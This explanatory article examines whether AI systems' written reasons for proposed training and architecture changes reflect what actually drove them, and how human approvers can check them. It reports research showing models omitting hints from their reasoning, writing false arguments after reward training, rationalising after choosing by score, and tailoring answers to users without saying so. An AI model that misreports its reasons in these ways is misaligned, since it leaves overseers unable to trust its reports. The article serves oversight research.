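# Faithfulness of AI-written justifications for proposed training and architecture changes

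## What the approver receives and what the written reasons claim

Some AI systems now propose changes to how engineers train or build a model, test those changes in experiments, and write a document that reports the results and gives reasons for the change. Faithfulness is how well those reasons match what led the system to its proposal. It becomes a practical problem when a person must approve a change before it goes into a model, because most of what that person knows about the change comes from the system that proposed it.

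The proposing system is the AI system that suggests the change and writes the case for it. The approver is the person or committee that decides whether the change goes ahead, and the write-up is the finished document the approver reads. A typical proposal would change the loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors during training), the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model to reduce those errors), the mix of training data, or the design of the network.

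AI-proposed training and architecture changes often make models worse. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had several models propose changes to architecture, training objective and optimization, then ran the experiments. On language models that predict text from left to right, 52.5% of the proposals from OpenAI's GPT-6-sol produced a worse model than the unchanged recipe. This fell to 29.6% when GPT-6-sol had 300 past experiments in its context. Lin and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-parameter model specifically to propose changes, but 39.2% of its proposals still produced worse models.

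Other systems have a wider scope. The agents in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) edit code, submit experiments and revise their next proposals based on scores that an outside evaluator controls. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents running Claude Opus 5.5 work without research advice from humans. They write their own data and training programs for post-training, the stage that shapes how a model follows instructions and reasons.

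Some of this work has no approver. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) let one agent act as the only researcher on an image-recognition network for about ten weeks. It made roughly a hundred proposals, kept each change that beat its current best and reverted the rest. Humans set the phases, repaired faults and amended the brief, but they never approved or rejected individual changes. It is hard to tell from outside how often people at the large AI companies do. In a RAND paper, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting on how far model improvements trace back to ideas from AI.

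### Where the demand for approval comes from

The best-known demand for human approval comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and international scientists. The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao attended, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the red lines the participants agreed on. One of them, "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", is that no system "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". It also covers creating "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

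Read strictly, the rule leaves out much current work. For example, a large model that tunes the training of a model a hundredth of its size is neither improving itself nor creating its equal. The rule applies when the proposing system works on its own successor, and Sarma and colleagues report that no disclosed system designs its own successors. But a human can still approve a change that an AI system suggested for the next large model, and that case is close to what the rule covers. The rule requires assistance as well as approval, and signing a write-up would hardly count as assistance.

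The statement's red line on deception forbids systems that can consistently cause designers or regulators to misjudge whether the system is likely, or able, to cross the other red lines. A write-up that hid how a change would affect a successor's abilities could fall under it. The statement puts the burden of proof on developers, and IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting in Venice, would have them make their case to domestic authorities. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, IDAIS called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" with an international body to coordinate standards.

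What the Beijing text lacks is any account of what an approver must know for the approval to count. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, took up that gap. They write that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear", and they recommend four safeguards:

- Developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and assure their safety, even as AI takes over those processes.
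- Developers should have tools to detect internal AI agents that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting training runs that nobody authorised.
- Developers should promptly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from the work.
- Developers should protect critical AI software from theft, by AI systems as well as by people.

The recommendations depend on two thresholds. The first is reached when AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. The second, which governs protection against theft, is reached when rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible. The paper came out of a workshop of about twenty people, and its recommendations are not binding.

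Clymer and colleagues want developers to "fully understand" how their models come about, and not to rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling justification. The demand for understanding is the important one for an approver, and it is hard to meet. A person who has read only the write-up understands the change second-hand, through an AI system's assessment of its own experiments. The restriction on AI assessment covers safety evidence, so on a literal reading it might not apply to a proposal that claims only a better score. But a change to the training data or the loss can alter a model's behaviour as well as its score, and an approver can't tell from a paragraph about the score whether the behaviour has changed.

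### The parts of a training experiment

A training run is one complete pass through the process that produces a model. The model's internal numbers, called parameters, start out random, and the training program adjusts them step by step on a large body of data to reduce the loss, a measure of error. For a language model, the loss is usually the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of one quarter gives 2 bits. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment, and a warm-up is an initial period in which the learning rate rises from near zero to its full value.

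A claim of improvement compares a change with a baseline, which is the unchanged model or method. A benchmark is a fixed test with a fixed scoring rule. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) gives AI researchers a complete environment for such comparisons, with a problem, a baseline codebase, a benchmark, fixed training and evaluation data, and metrics. One of its tasks is to train a language model with 124 million parameters, and the score is the time training takes to reach a loss of 3.28 on text set aside for evaluation. Lin and colleagues score a proposal by subtracting the loss with the change from the baseline's loss, so a positive number means improvement.

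Two runs of the same recipe end with different scores if they use different seeds. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Lin and colleagues ran each baseline three times to measure this effect. For a model of 153 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the standard deviation between runs was 0.0011 bits per byte of text. For a model of the same family and size trained on 4 billion tokens, it was 0.0056. A gain of 0.003 would be nearly three standard deviations in the first setting and about half of one in the second. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but these figures show why an approver can learn little from the difference between two scores alone.

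Replication means that someone other than the proposing system reruns the claimed comparison. The cost is significant even for a model that is very small by current standards. Lin and colleagues put a single run of a 486-million-parameter model at about 45 hours on one Nvidia B200 chip, so three seeds each for the baseline and the changed recipe would take about 270 chip-hours.

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a change and keeps the rest fixed to measure what that part contributes. The result depends on what surrounds the part. In Safdar and Saadeldin's study, the agent's first successful proposal added a feed-forward layer (a standard processing step) to each block of the network, and accuracy rose by 21.41 percentage points. When the agent later tried a much-improved network without feed-forward layers, accuracy fell by only 1.07 points.

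### Faithful, plausible and true

A stated reason is faithful if it matches what actually drove the choice, plausible if it convinces a reader, and correct if it is true about the world. A reason can have any of these properties without the others.

Suppose a system proposes gradient clipping, which caps the size of any single adjustment during training, and writes, "Training is unstable, and clipping will steady it." The table gives four hypothetical accounts of how the system came to write that sentence.

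| | The reason is correct | The reason is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| **The reason is faithful** | The system saw the loss jump in the logs and chose clipping to stop the jumps. Clipping stops them. | The system saw the jumps and chose clipping to stop them. A corrupted data file causes the jumps, and clipping leaves them as they were. |
| **The reason is unfaithful** | The system tried forty settings, kept the one with the best score and added the sentence afterwards. Training was unstable all the same, and clipping does steady it. | The system tried forty settings, kept the best and added the sentence afterwards. Training was never unstable, and the score came from a lucky seed. |

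The approver reads the same sentence in every case. Its plausibility can't help to tell the four apart, since the words don't change.

The system in the table's lower row has produced a post hoc justification, a reason composed after the choice was made on other grounds. Such a reason is unfaithful, but it can still be true. The agent in Safdar and Saadeldin's study twice tried splitting its attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates pieces of the input to one another) into several parallel heads, and accuracy fell by 1.13 and 0.36 points. It then produced what they call "a clean post-hoc explanation", that dividing the input among several heads leaves each head too little to work with. This was not the reason for keeping a single head, because under the loop's rules the scores had already determined that choice. The explanation may well be right, though, and Safdar and Saadeldin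 point to an earlier published network that uses a single head for the same reason.

Faithful reasons matter most when a result is hard to replicate. If others can easily repeat the comparison and the score still improves, how the system arrived at the idea matters little. The best of forty settings will often look good by luck alone, and an approver who knew about the other thirty-nine would discount the score, but the sentence about instability doesn't mention them. Approvers can also use reasons to predict where a change will stop working. If clipping helps because training is unstable, it should do little for a stable run. An approver who uses that reasoning to decide about a much larger model may be relying on a consideration that played no part in the choice. The larger the model, the fewer trial runs are practical, and the more approvers have to rely on the reasons.

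Faithfulness doesn't guarantee correctness either. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue this about the software tools that scientists use to explain their predictive models. Suppose a model predicts a disease accurately from scans, and a tool correctly reports that the model relies on one patch of the image. The model is reliable and the explanation is faithful, but neither fact shows that the patch has anything to do with how the disease works. Oh and Jin hold that this gap would remain even with perfect reliability and faithfulness, because neither assessment takes the structure of the disease as an input. A faithful explanation can suggest a hypothesis, but testing it requires outside evidence. Oh and Jin don't discuss research agents, but their argument applies there too. An approver who knew for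 certain that a system chose a change because it expected a given effect would still have to find out whether the effect exists.

### Four kinds of claim

A write-up usually reads as one continuous case. It contains at least four kinds of claim, and they need different evidence.

| Kind | What it states | Check that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice claim | Why the system picked this change over others | Question the system, and compare its answers with its reasoning trace and earlier notes |
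| Result claim | That the change improves a measured quantity by a given amount | Replication with several seeds |
| Mechanism claim | Which part of the change produces the gain, and how | Ablation |
| Completeness claim | That the write-up leaves out nothing material | Compare the write-up with the run record |

The reasoning trace is the text a model produces while working, before its final answer or write-up. The run record consists of the logs, code, settings and scores of every experiment the system ran, whether or not the write-up mentions it.

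Strictly speaking, faithfulness applies only to choice claims, because only they are about the system itself. They are also the hardest to settle, since experiments on the proposed model can't show why the system proposed it, and researchers have found that language models can omit from their stated reasons what actually influenced their choices. The log in Safdar and Saadeldin's study contains a mild example of an agent's notes not matching its actions. Late in the programme, the notes repeatedly urged a pivot to a fundamentally different kind of design, but the agent's next proposal was another small variation on its existing one. The agent also had to record its motivation, the literature it drew on and the exact change before each run, as any approver would want, and it added the result and a short interpretation afterwards. A motivation recorded before the score can't be a rationalisation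 of that score, though it can still be unfaithful in other ways.

Claims about results are the easiest to check but also the easiest to overstate. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), an agent's modified optimizers beat two established ones throughout training, but the human researchers warn that one architecture and one dataset allow no definitive conclusion. Their caution is reasonable, since Safdar and Saadeldin's agent found that the effect of label smoothing depended on the setting. Label smoothing, which changes the loss to discourage full confidence in any one answer, lowered the score by 0.13 points on a small network with an easy image dataset and raised it by 0.30 points on a larger network with a harder one. Both results can be right, but a write-up that reported either one without its setting would be misleading.

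Lin and colleagues separate some of these claims in a curated library of "mechanism cards", one for each type of change. The card for the final stretch of the learning-rate schedule contains a hypothesis (letting the rate fall further at the end helps where the existing recipe stops short of zero), a prediction about which models will benefit most, and the evidence so far. The change improved all 15 runs in one model family, 3 of 4 in another and only 1 of 8 in a third, whose recipe already brought the rate down to zero. The hypothesis is a mechanism claim that specifies where the change should fail to help, so the poor result in the third family supports it. The card contains no choice claim, so a write-up in this format would not give the approver one.

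### An invented proposal

The following write-up is invented. A system proposes a new recipe for training a language model and gives its case in six sentences:

> The current recipe leaves the model overconfident about rare words. I added a loss term rather than change the optimizer or the network because the term acts on this overconfidence directly. The new recipe also lengthens the learning-rate warm-up and filters low-quality documents out of the training data. With these changes, the benchmark score rises from 61.0 to 62.5 points. The added loss term produces the gain by penalising overconfident predictions. I recommend the new recipe for the next training run.

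It is a perfectly ordinary paragraph, and a busy approver might well sign it. Sorted by kind, the sentences look like this:

| Sentence in the invented write-up | Kind of claim | Evidence the approver would need |
|---|---|---|
| The model is overconfident about rare words | Mechanism (the fault that the loss term should cure) | A measurement of the baseline's confidence on rare words |
| The system chose the loss term because it acts on that fault | Choice | The reasoning trace and notes from before the runs |
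| The recipe also has a longer warm-up and a data filter | Completeness (these are all the changes) | A comparison of the old and new code, settings and data |
| The score rises from 61.0 to 62.5 | Result | Repeated runs of both recipes |
| The loss term produces the gain | Mechanism | Runs with and without the loss term |
| The system recommends the recipe | Completeness, by implication | The full run record |

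The sentence about overconfidence supports the account of how the loss term works, and the system also offers it as the motive for the choice. A measurement could confirm that the baseline is overconfident without showing whether the system considered overconfidence before it saw the scores.

The write-up attributes the 1.5-point gain to the loss term, but that gain was measured with all three changes applied together. Including or omitting each change gives eight possible recipes, and the write-up reports scores for only two of them, the one with no changes and the one with all three. Those two scores fit equally well with the loss term producing the whole gain, the data filter producing it, or the loss term lowering the score by half a point while the other two changes raise it by two. Bundles are common enough that 74 of the 300 proposals Lin and colleagues ran to build up their experimental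 records combined two types of change.

The invented write-up also omits how many seeds each score is based on and whether the system tried other recipes first. An approver who accepts the scores of 61.0 and 62.5 is therefore assuming that there were enough seeds and that the winning recipe was not selected from many discarded attempts.

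## What asking a model for its reasons can establish

An approver's quickest check on a choice claim is to ask the proposing system why it picked the change and to read the reasoning trace it produced while picking. This takes minutes, whereas replicating even a small result can take hundreds of chip-hours. But the answer and the trace are more text from the system whose text is in doubt. Researchers have measured how much such text reveals about what drove a model's output, mostly using exam questions, because experimenters can plant a known cause in them.

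### Where a reason can get lost

A reason can be present in three layers: the computation, the reasoning trace and the write-up. The computation is the arithmetic inside the network that produces each word, and it includes whatever drives a choice. The reasoning trace is what the system writes while working, and the system may or may not draw on it when composing the write-up. Something can sway the computation without the system ever writing it down. The system can also record a reason in the trace and then leave it out of the write-up.

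In the invented proposal, the system's stated reason for the new loss term is that the model is overconfident about rare words. Suppose the system actually kept the term because a run that included it had the best score in a log. If the trace contains a line such as "best score so far, keep this one", an approver who reads it will find the real reason. But the trace might go straight from the log to rare words, without giving the score as a reason. The trace and the write-up would then agree but both be unfaithful, and comparing them would reassure the approver without revealing the real reason.

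### The hint experiment

Researchers look for reasons lost before the trace by planting a cause and checking whether the model writes it down. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the experiment in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer and its trace.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B.
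3. Count the hint as influential only if the answer changes and the new answer is the hinted one.
4. In those cases, check whether the model acknowledges the hint in its trace.

The faithfulness rate is the number of acknowledged hints divided by the number of influential ones. If a hint changes 40 answers and the model acknowledges it in 10 of those traces, the rate is 25%. The hint is the only difference between the two prompts, so a switch to the hinted answer is good evidence that the hint caused the switch. The evidence is weaker for any single question, since a model whose answers vary between runs could pick the hinted option by chance.

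According to Young, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that biases such as suggested answers changed models' answers without being mentioned in the models' explanations. Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, cut short or corrupted the reasoning of Claude models and found that how much the reasoning affected the answer varied widely from task to task.

These experiments came before reasoning models, which developers train to write a long trace before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the hint experiment to two early reasoning models. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. For more troubling hints, including one about unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The unfaithful traces were longer on average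 than the faithful ones, so an approver shouldn't take a long trace as a sign of candour.

The Anthropic researchers then rewarded models in training for choosing the hinted wrong answers. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote a false argument for the wrong option. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a similar result for arithmetic, in which a model followed wrong hints more often as training went on but still rarely mentioned them. Four changes to the training method substantially increased the mentions, so developers have some control over the problem. A system trained to raise benchmark scores could likewise learn shortcuts that it doesn't mention.

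### Newer models and the trouble with a single rate

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The 41,832 runs produced 10,276 influential hints. With Claude Sonnet 4 judging the traces, the models acknowledged 69.7% of these hints. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation.

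At least for R1, which was in both studies, much of the apparent gain from 25% and 39% to about 70% may come from the measurement rather than progress. R1's rate was 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that DeepSeek may have updated the model, and that his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgment.

The choice of judge matters just as much within Young's own data. He also scored the traces with a keyword search and used a panel of three models for the unclear cases. On the hint about the professor, Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9% of the traces as faithful, while the other method counted 97.3%. A keyword search matches any mention of the professor, whereas Young had asked Claude whether the reasoning depended on the hint. An approver reading a trace has to make the same distinction, because a system may mention an earlier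 score in passing without writing that the score determined its decision.

How often models acknowledged a hint also depended heavily on the kind of hint. They acknowledged a hint about an illicit answer key 79.4% of the time, but only 35.5% of the time when the hint was that they had already given this answer in an earlier conversation. This is a bad sign for research agents, because what an agent reads nearly always includes its own earlier decisions.

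Models can also rationalise without any hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". The models sometimes argued coherently for "yes" both times, apparently because of a bias towards that word. The rate of such rationalisation was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on. The Claude rate is far lower than any in the hint experiments, but they can't be compared directly because hint studies count only cases in which something has already swayed the answer.

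### What appears in the trace and not in the answer

For an approver who receives only a write-up, the more pressing worry is that the system may have left out something it wrote down while working. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases in which a model had given the hinted answer and searched the traces and the final answers separately for words related to the hint.

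| | Hint words in the answer | No hint words in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Hint words in the trace** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **No hint words in the trace** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, a reader of the answer alone would have missed a hint that appeared in the trace. The models differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had hint words in 93% of its traces but in none of its 819 answers, while Qwen3.5-27B usually repeated them in the answer. Models tended to cite the professor openly, with hint words in both the trace and the answer in 58.8% of cases, but with the illicit answer key, 62.7% of cases had them only in the trace.

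The 55.4% isn't a rate of concealment. Young's keywords include ordinary words such as "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", which can appear by chance in a trace of several thousand words. Final answers to multiple-choice questions are also short, and nobody had asked the models to list their influences. Young suspects a side effect of training rather than deliberate deception. Readers expect a research write-up, unlike a multiple-choice answer, to disclose its grounds, so omissions could be more or less common there. (Write-ups can also mislead readers about the experiments, which they can detect only from the run record.) Still, the answer almost never mentioned a hint that the trace didn't, so an approver with time to read only one of them learns more about influences from the trace.

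### Information that arrives through tools

In a standard hint experiment, the hint is in the user's message, but a research agent gets most of its information from tools that open logs, search papers and read scores. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* ("chain of thought" is another name for the reasoning trace). They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which an answer could favor either side, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, along with material that revealed which side the user favored. The material appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. It was either a plain summary or raw data, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

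Gema and colleagues then took the answers that followed the user's preference and checked whether the model had written in its trace that it was tailoring the answer. All 15 models wrote this less often when the material came through a tool, and less often when it was raw. Across all cases with such material, the share of answers that followed the preference without this statement was 3 to 21 percentage points higher with tools, depending on the model.

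Asking models to be more open gave mixed results. Telling them to attribute every piece of information to its source narrowed the gap between how open they were about tools and about the user's message in seven models, but widened it in four. In four of the seven where it narrowed, the main reason was that the models became less open about the user's message. Telling models that a monitor would review their reasoning didn't reliably help either.

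The researchers also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, try to spot the tailored answers. They measured its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random tailored answer above a random untailored one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Luna scored 0.71 to 0.73 when it could read the traces. This was 0.01 to 0.02 higher than with the visible conversation alone when the preference was in the user's message, and not detectably higher when the preference came through a tool.

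Of these experiments, this one is closest to an agent's situation, but it only loosely resembles it. The researchers wrote its single tool call in advance, and pleasing a user is different from choosing an optimizer. Still, a benchmark score in a log file is raw material that arrives through a tool, and every model did worst with that combination.

### The case for self-explanations

Hint experiments are designed to catch failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked instead whether a model's explanations contain anything useful. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

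They took seven datasets, mostly tables of facts about people, and turned each row into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease. A model answered and explained its answer. The researchers then picked a second row that differed from the first in at most two features and asked a different model, the predictor, how the first model would answer it. The predictor guessed once without the explanation and once with it. If *A*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and *A*₁ its accuracy with them, the measure is

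(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver. For example, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% gives 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. It was positive for every model, and the conclusion held when the researchers used reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users. A model's account of itself therefore contains information about how it decides, and an approver who ignored all such accounts would lose that information.

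But for 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle carry on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. In two of the medical and income datasets, the features most associated with misleading explanations were mostly technical ones, such as radiation therapy, rather than sensitive ones, such as race. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have difficulty putting technical reasoning into words. That difficulty may also affect explanations of training changes, which are technical almost by definition.

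Roughly nine tenths of the gain from a model's explanations remains when a different model, with no access to the first model's internals, writes them. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude 4.5 family and from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. The drop was consistent across all five families, which the researchers read as evidence of self-knowledge. Still, an approver who finds the proposing system's explanation illuminating may mostly be getting a competent reading of the situation that another model could have supplied.

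Mayne and colleagues caution that their results are averages over classification tasks and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. The gain was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, and for some models on some datasets it was zero or negative.

### Whether the written reasoning does any work

Anthropic acknowledged as a limitation that the questions in its study were too easy to require written reasoning. When a model can answer without writing out its reasoning, what it writes need not reflect how it reached the answer. If a task is hard enough that the model has to work it out in text, the text should be more informative.

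Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by corrupting one step of a correct worked solution, deleting everything after it and making the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, the written step hadn't determined it, and they call the reasoning decorative. If the error carried through to a wrong answer, they call it load-bearing. With Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, the error carried through in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on a general knowledge exam and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. The model's normal accuracy on the three was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in the hard set's multistep arithmetic problems, 64.5% of the errors carried through, which rules out the type of error as the main explanation for the differences between the tests.

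All three models in the study had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the one trained specifically for reasoning followed the planted errors much less. A reasoning trace can also be unfaithful even when the answer depends on every line of it, because it can still omit a decisive influence.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much single steps mattered without corrupting anything. They restarted a model 50 times from each point in its trace and recorded how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wondered whether it had made a mistake, in sentences that looked almost interchangeable. One had no effect, and the other raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. Traces on competition mathematics nearly always contained at least one step that mattered in this way, while traces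 on easy problems contained one less often, which fits Jia and Mu's result.

The important steps were hard to spot from the text. When Du and colleagues asked AI judges to find them, the best off-the-shelf judge scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. They didn't test human readers. An approver who skims a trace and picks the passage that sounds decisive has no particular reason to trust that impression.

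Anthropic found that faithfulness was lower on harder questions, which seems to conflict with Jia and Mu's finding that written reasoning matters more on harder tasks. A test by Du and colleagues suggests a way to reconcile the two. They gave a small model 100 moral questions, and 58% of its traces contained at least one consequential step. When they added a cue that suggested an answer, this fell to 15%. Difficulty makes a model rely on its written reasoning when it has no other way to reach the answer. A hint gives it another way, and is most useful when the question is hard.

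A research agent does some tasks that require written reasoning and some that don't. It probably has to reason in text to work out from a log why training became unstable, so its trace is likely to be worth reading. It needs hardly any reasoning to pick the highest of forty scores, and if it then explains its choice with a paragraph about rare words, that paragraph played no part in the choice. An approver should give more weight to the parts of a trace where the system had to work something out.

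### Changing the input and watching the behaviour

A more direct way to find out what causes a behaviour is to change the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellows programme, automates this with a system called CHIVE. The system samples 30 responses to each of many prompts. An AI investigator then looks for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how the behaviour's frequency changes.

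In one case, a short function took two parameters, *max* and *min*, multiplied a random fraction by *max*, rounded down and added *min*. With *max* set to 10 and *min* to 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters *a* and *b*, the model made the mistake in 1 of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

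Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to test interpretability tools, which try to read a model's reasoning from its activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. They gave an AI predictor a transcript and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit had moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had moved it by at most 15. Some predictors could also consult one of three tools:

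- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which turns activations into a verbal description
- a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into labelled features

None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the transcript alone. The researchers got the same result with predictors from three companies and after many attempts to get more out of the tools. The tools' output usually covered both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. For the edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

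These were mostly simple behaviours, such as coding slips, and the tools may do better on more sophisticated ones. On Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools "should only be treated as suggestive evidence". If a developer offers an approver a readout of the proposing system's activations to support the system's stated reasons, the approver shouldn't treat it as settling questions that the trace left unanswered.

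The same experiments also offer evidence on whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcripts. The researchers then trained two small models on data about each other, and each predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. This conflicts with the advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, but they tested a different ability. They studied free explanations by large models, while Karvonen and colleagues studied trained yes-or-no predictions by small ones. The question is open, but an approver risks little by assuming that the proposing system has no special insight into itself.

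Training the models to write open explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

### From exam questions to days of research

None of these experiments follows a system through days of work on a design, but some of their findings still apply to such work. A few clear cases are enough to establish that a model can omit what changed its output and write a fluent argument instead. An approver therefore can't assume a trace is complete, however reasonable it sounds.

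The rates from the hint studies don't apply to training proposals. R1's rate nearly doubled between two studies with similar designs, so nobody can tell an approver that 25% or 70% of the influences on a proposal will appear in its trace. The models also differ; the four Athanor agents, for example, run on Claude Opus 5.5, which none of the hint studies tested.

An agent's reasoning traces could be more or less faithful in research than in experiments with much smaller tasks. Research is hard, so the agent should depend more on its written reasoning, and an agent that works for days has to leave itself notes, which puts more of what influences it into text. On the other hand, it gets its information through tools, works surrounded by its own past choices, and can always use a score to decide without reasoning. For the reasons above, I expect traces to be more faithful on diagnosis than on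 selection, but this is a guess from those experiments.

A design choice also rarely has a single cause. In a hint experiment, one sentence changes one answer, but Safdar and Saadeldin's agent built each proposal on what had survived from earlier ones. Such an agent could give a faithful reason for its latest step and still omit most of what led to it.

A trace from the time of a choice is better evidence of the system's reasons than an explanation given later. When an approver asks "why did you choose this?" after the work is over, the system computes a new answer from whatever notes and traces it has in front of it, rather than looking up a stored memory of the choice. If the notes and traces are missing, the answer is a guess about what a system like this one would have been thinking.

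An approver can't rerun weeks of research but can often rerun one decision. Suppose the developer of the invented system saved everything the system had in view just before it settled on the loss term. An engineer could swap two scores in the log, so that a different run appears to be the best, and sample the decision 30 times. If the system now prefers the other change and explains it just as fluently, then the score drove the choice, and the system added the sentence about overconfidence to it. The test needs no training runs, so it takes little compute. It covers only the final decision, not the earlier choices that determined which runs were in the log.

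### Questions worth asking

The useful questions are the ones whose answers an approver can check against something other than the system's word. For the invented proposal, they might include these:

- **What result would have changed your choice?** If overconfidence about rare words was the motive, the system should answer that it would have dropped the loss term had the baseline's confidence on rare words matched its accuracy. The approver can then check whether the system ever measured this before choosing. If it didn't, and nothing in its notes points to overconfidence, the stated motive looks doubtful.
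- **Which scores had you seen when you first wrote down this reason?** The dates in the trace and the notes should bear the answer out. A reason that first appears after the winning score of 62.5 deserves less weight as an account of the choice.
- **What did you try instead?** The invented write-up has the system choosing the loss term "rather than change the optimizer or the network". Either it ran those alternatives or it dismissed them without a test, and the approver should know which.
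- **Where should this change stop helping?** A loss term that cures overconfidence about rare words should help most on text with many rare words. That is a prediction, and somebody can test it.

Asking a model about a particular log, score or paper is more useful than asking it generally to be candid. Gema and colleagues' instruction to attribute all information to its source had mixed effects, and "did anything else influence you?" is a vaguer version of the same request.

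Two easy comparisons help the approver judge the answers. The first is to give the write-up to an unrelated model and ask it the same questions. If its answers are just as good, the proposing system's answers are little evidence of how it made the choice. The second is to ask the proposing system each question several times in separate sessions. If its answers conflict, at least some of them are wrong, but agreement proves little because a system can repeat the same rationalisation every time.

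Approvers should also keep their own preferences out of the questions. The models in Gema and colleagues' study often adapted their answers to what a user seemed to want without writing that they had. An approver who asks "you chose this because it's the simplest option, didn't you?" gives the model a hint about the preferred answer. The answers will be even less informative if developers have trained the system on which explanations win approval.

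## Comparing the write-up with the record of what was run

The proposing system writes its own answers and traces, but most of the run record comes from other programs. The training program logs its losses as it runs, and the cluster's scheduler stores the start and end time of every job. The explanation the system later gives doesn't change those files.

Comparing the write-up with the record is the main way to check a completeness claim. It also partly checks a result claim, since the approver can see whether the reported scores exist and which runs they came from. Only replication can show whether repeating those runs would give the same scores.

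The comparison has five steps:

1. Obtain the full run record, including failed and abandoned runs. Where possible it should come from the machines that did the work, not from a folder that the proposing system put together.
2. Count the runs, and check that their computing time adds up to what the project used.
3. Match each number in the write-up to a run, a metric, a dataset and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training).
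4. List the runs that the write-up leaves out, and find out how each differed from the ones it reports.
5. Search the trace, the code and the system's web or file searches for earlier work that the system used but didn't name.

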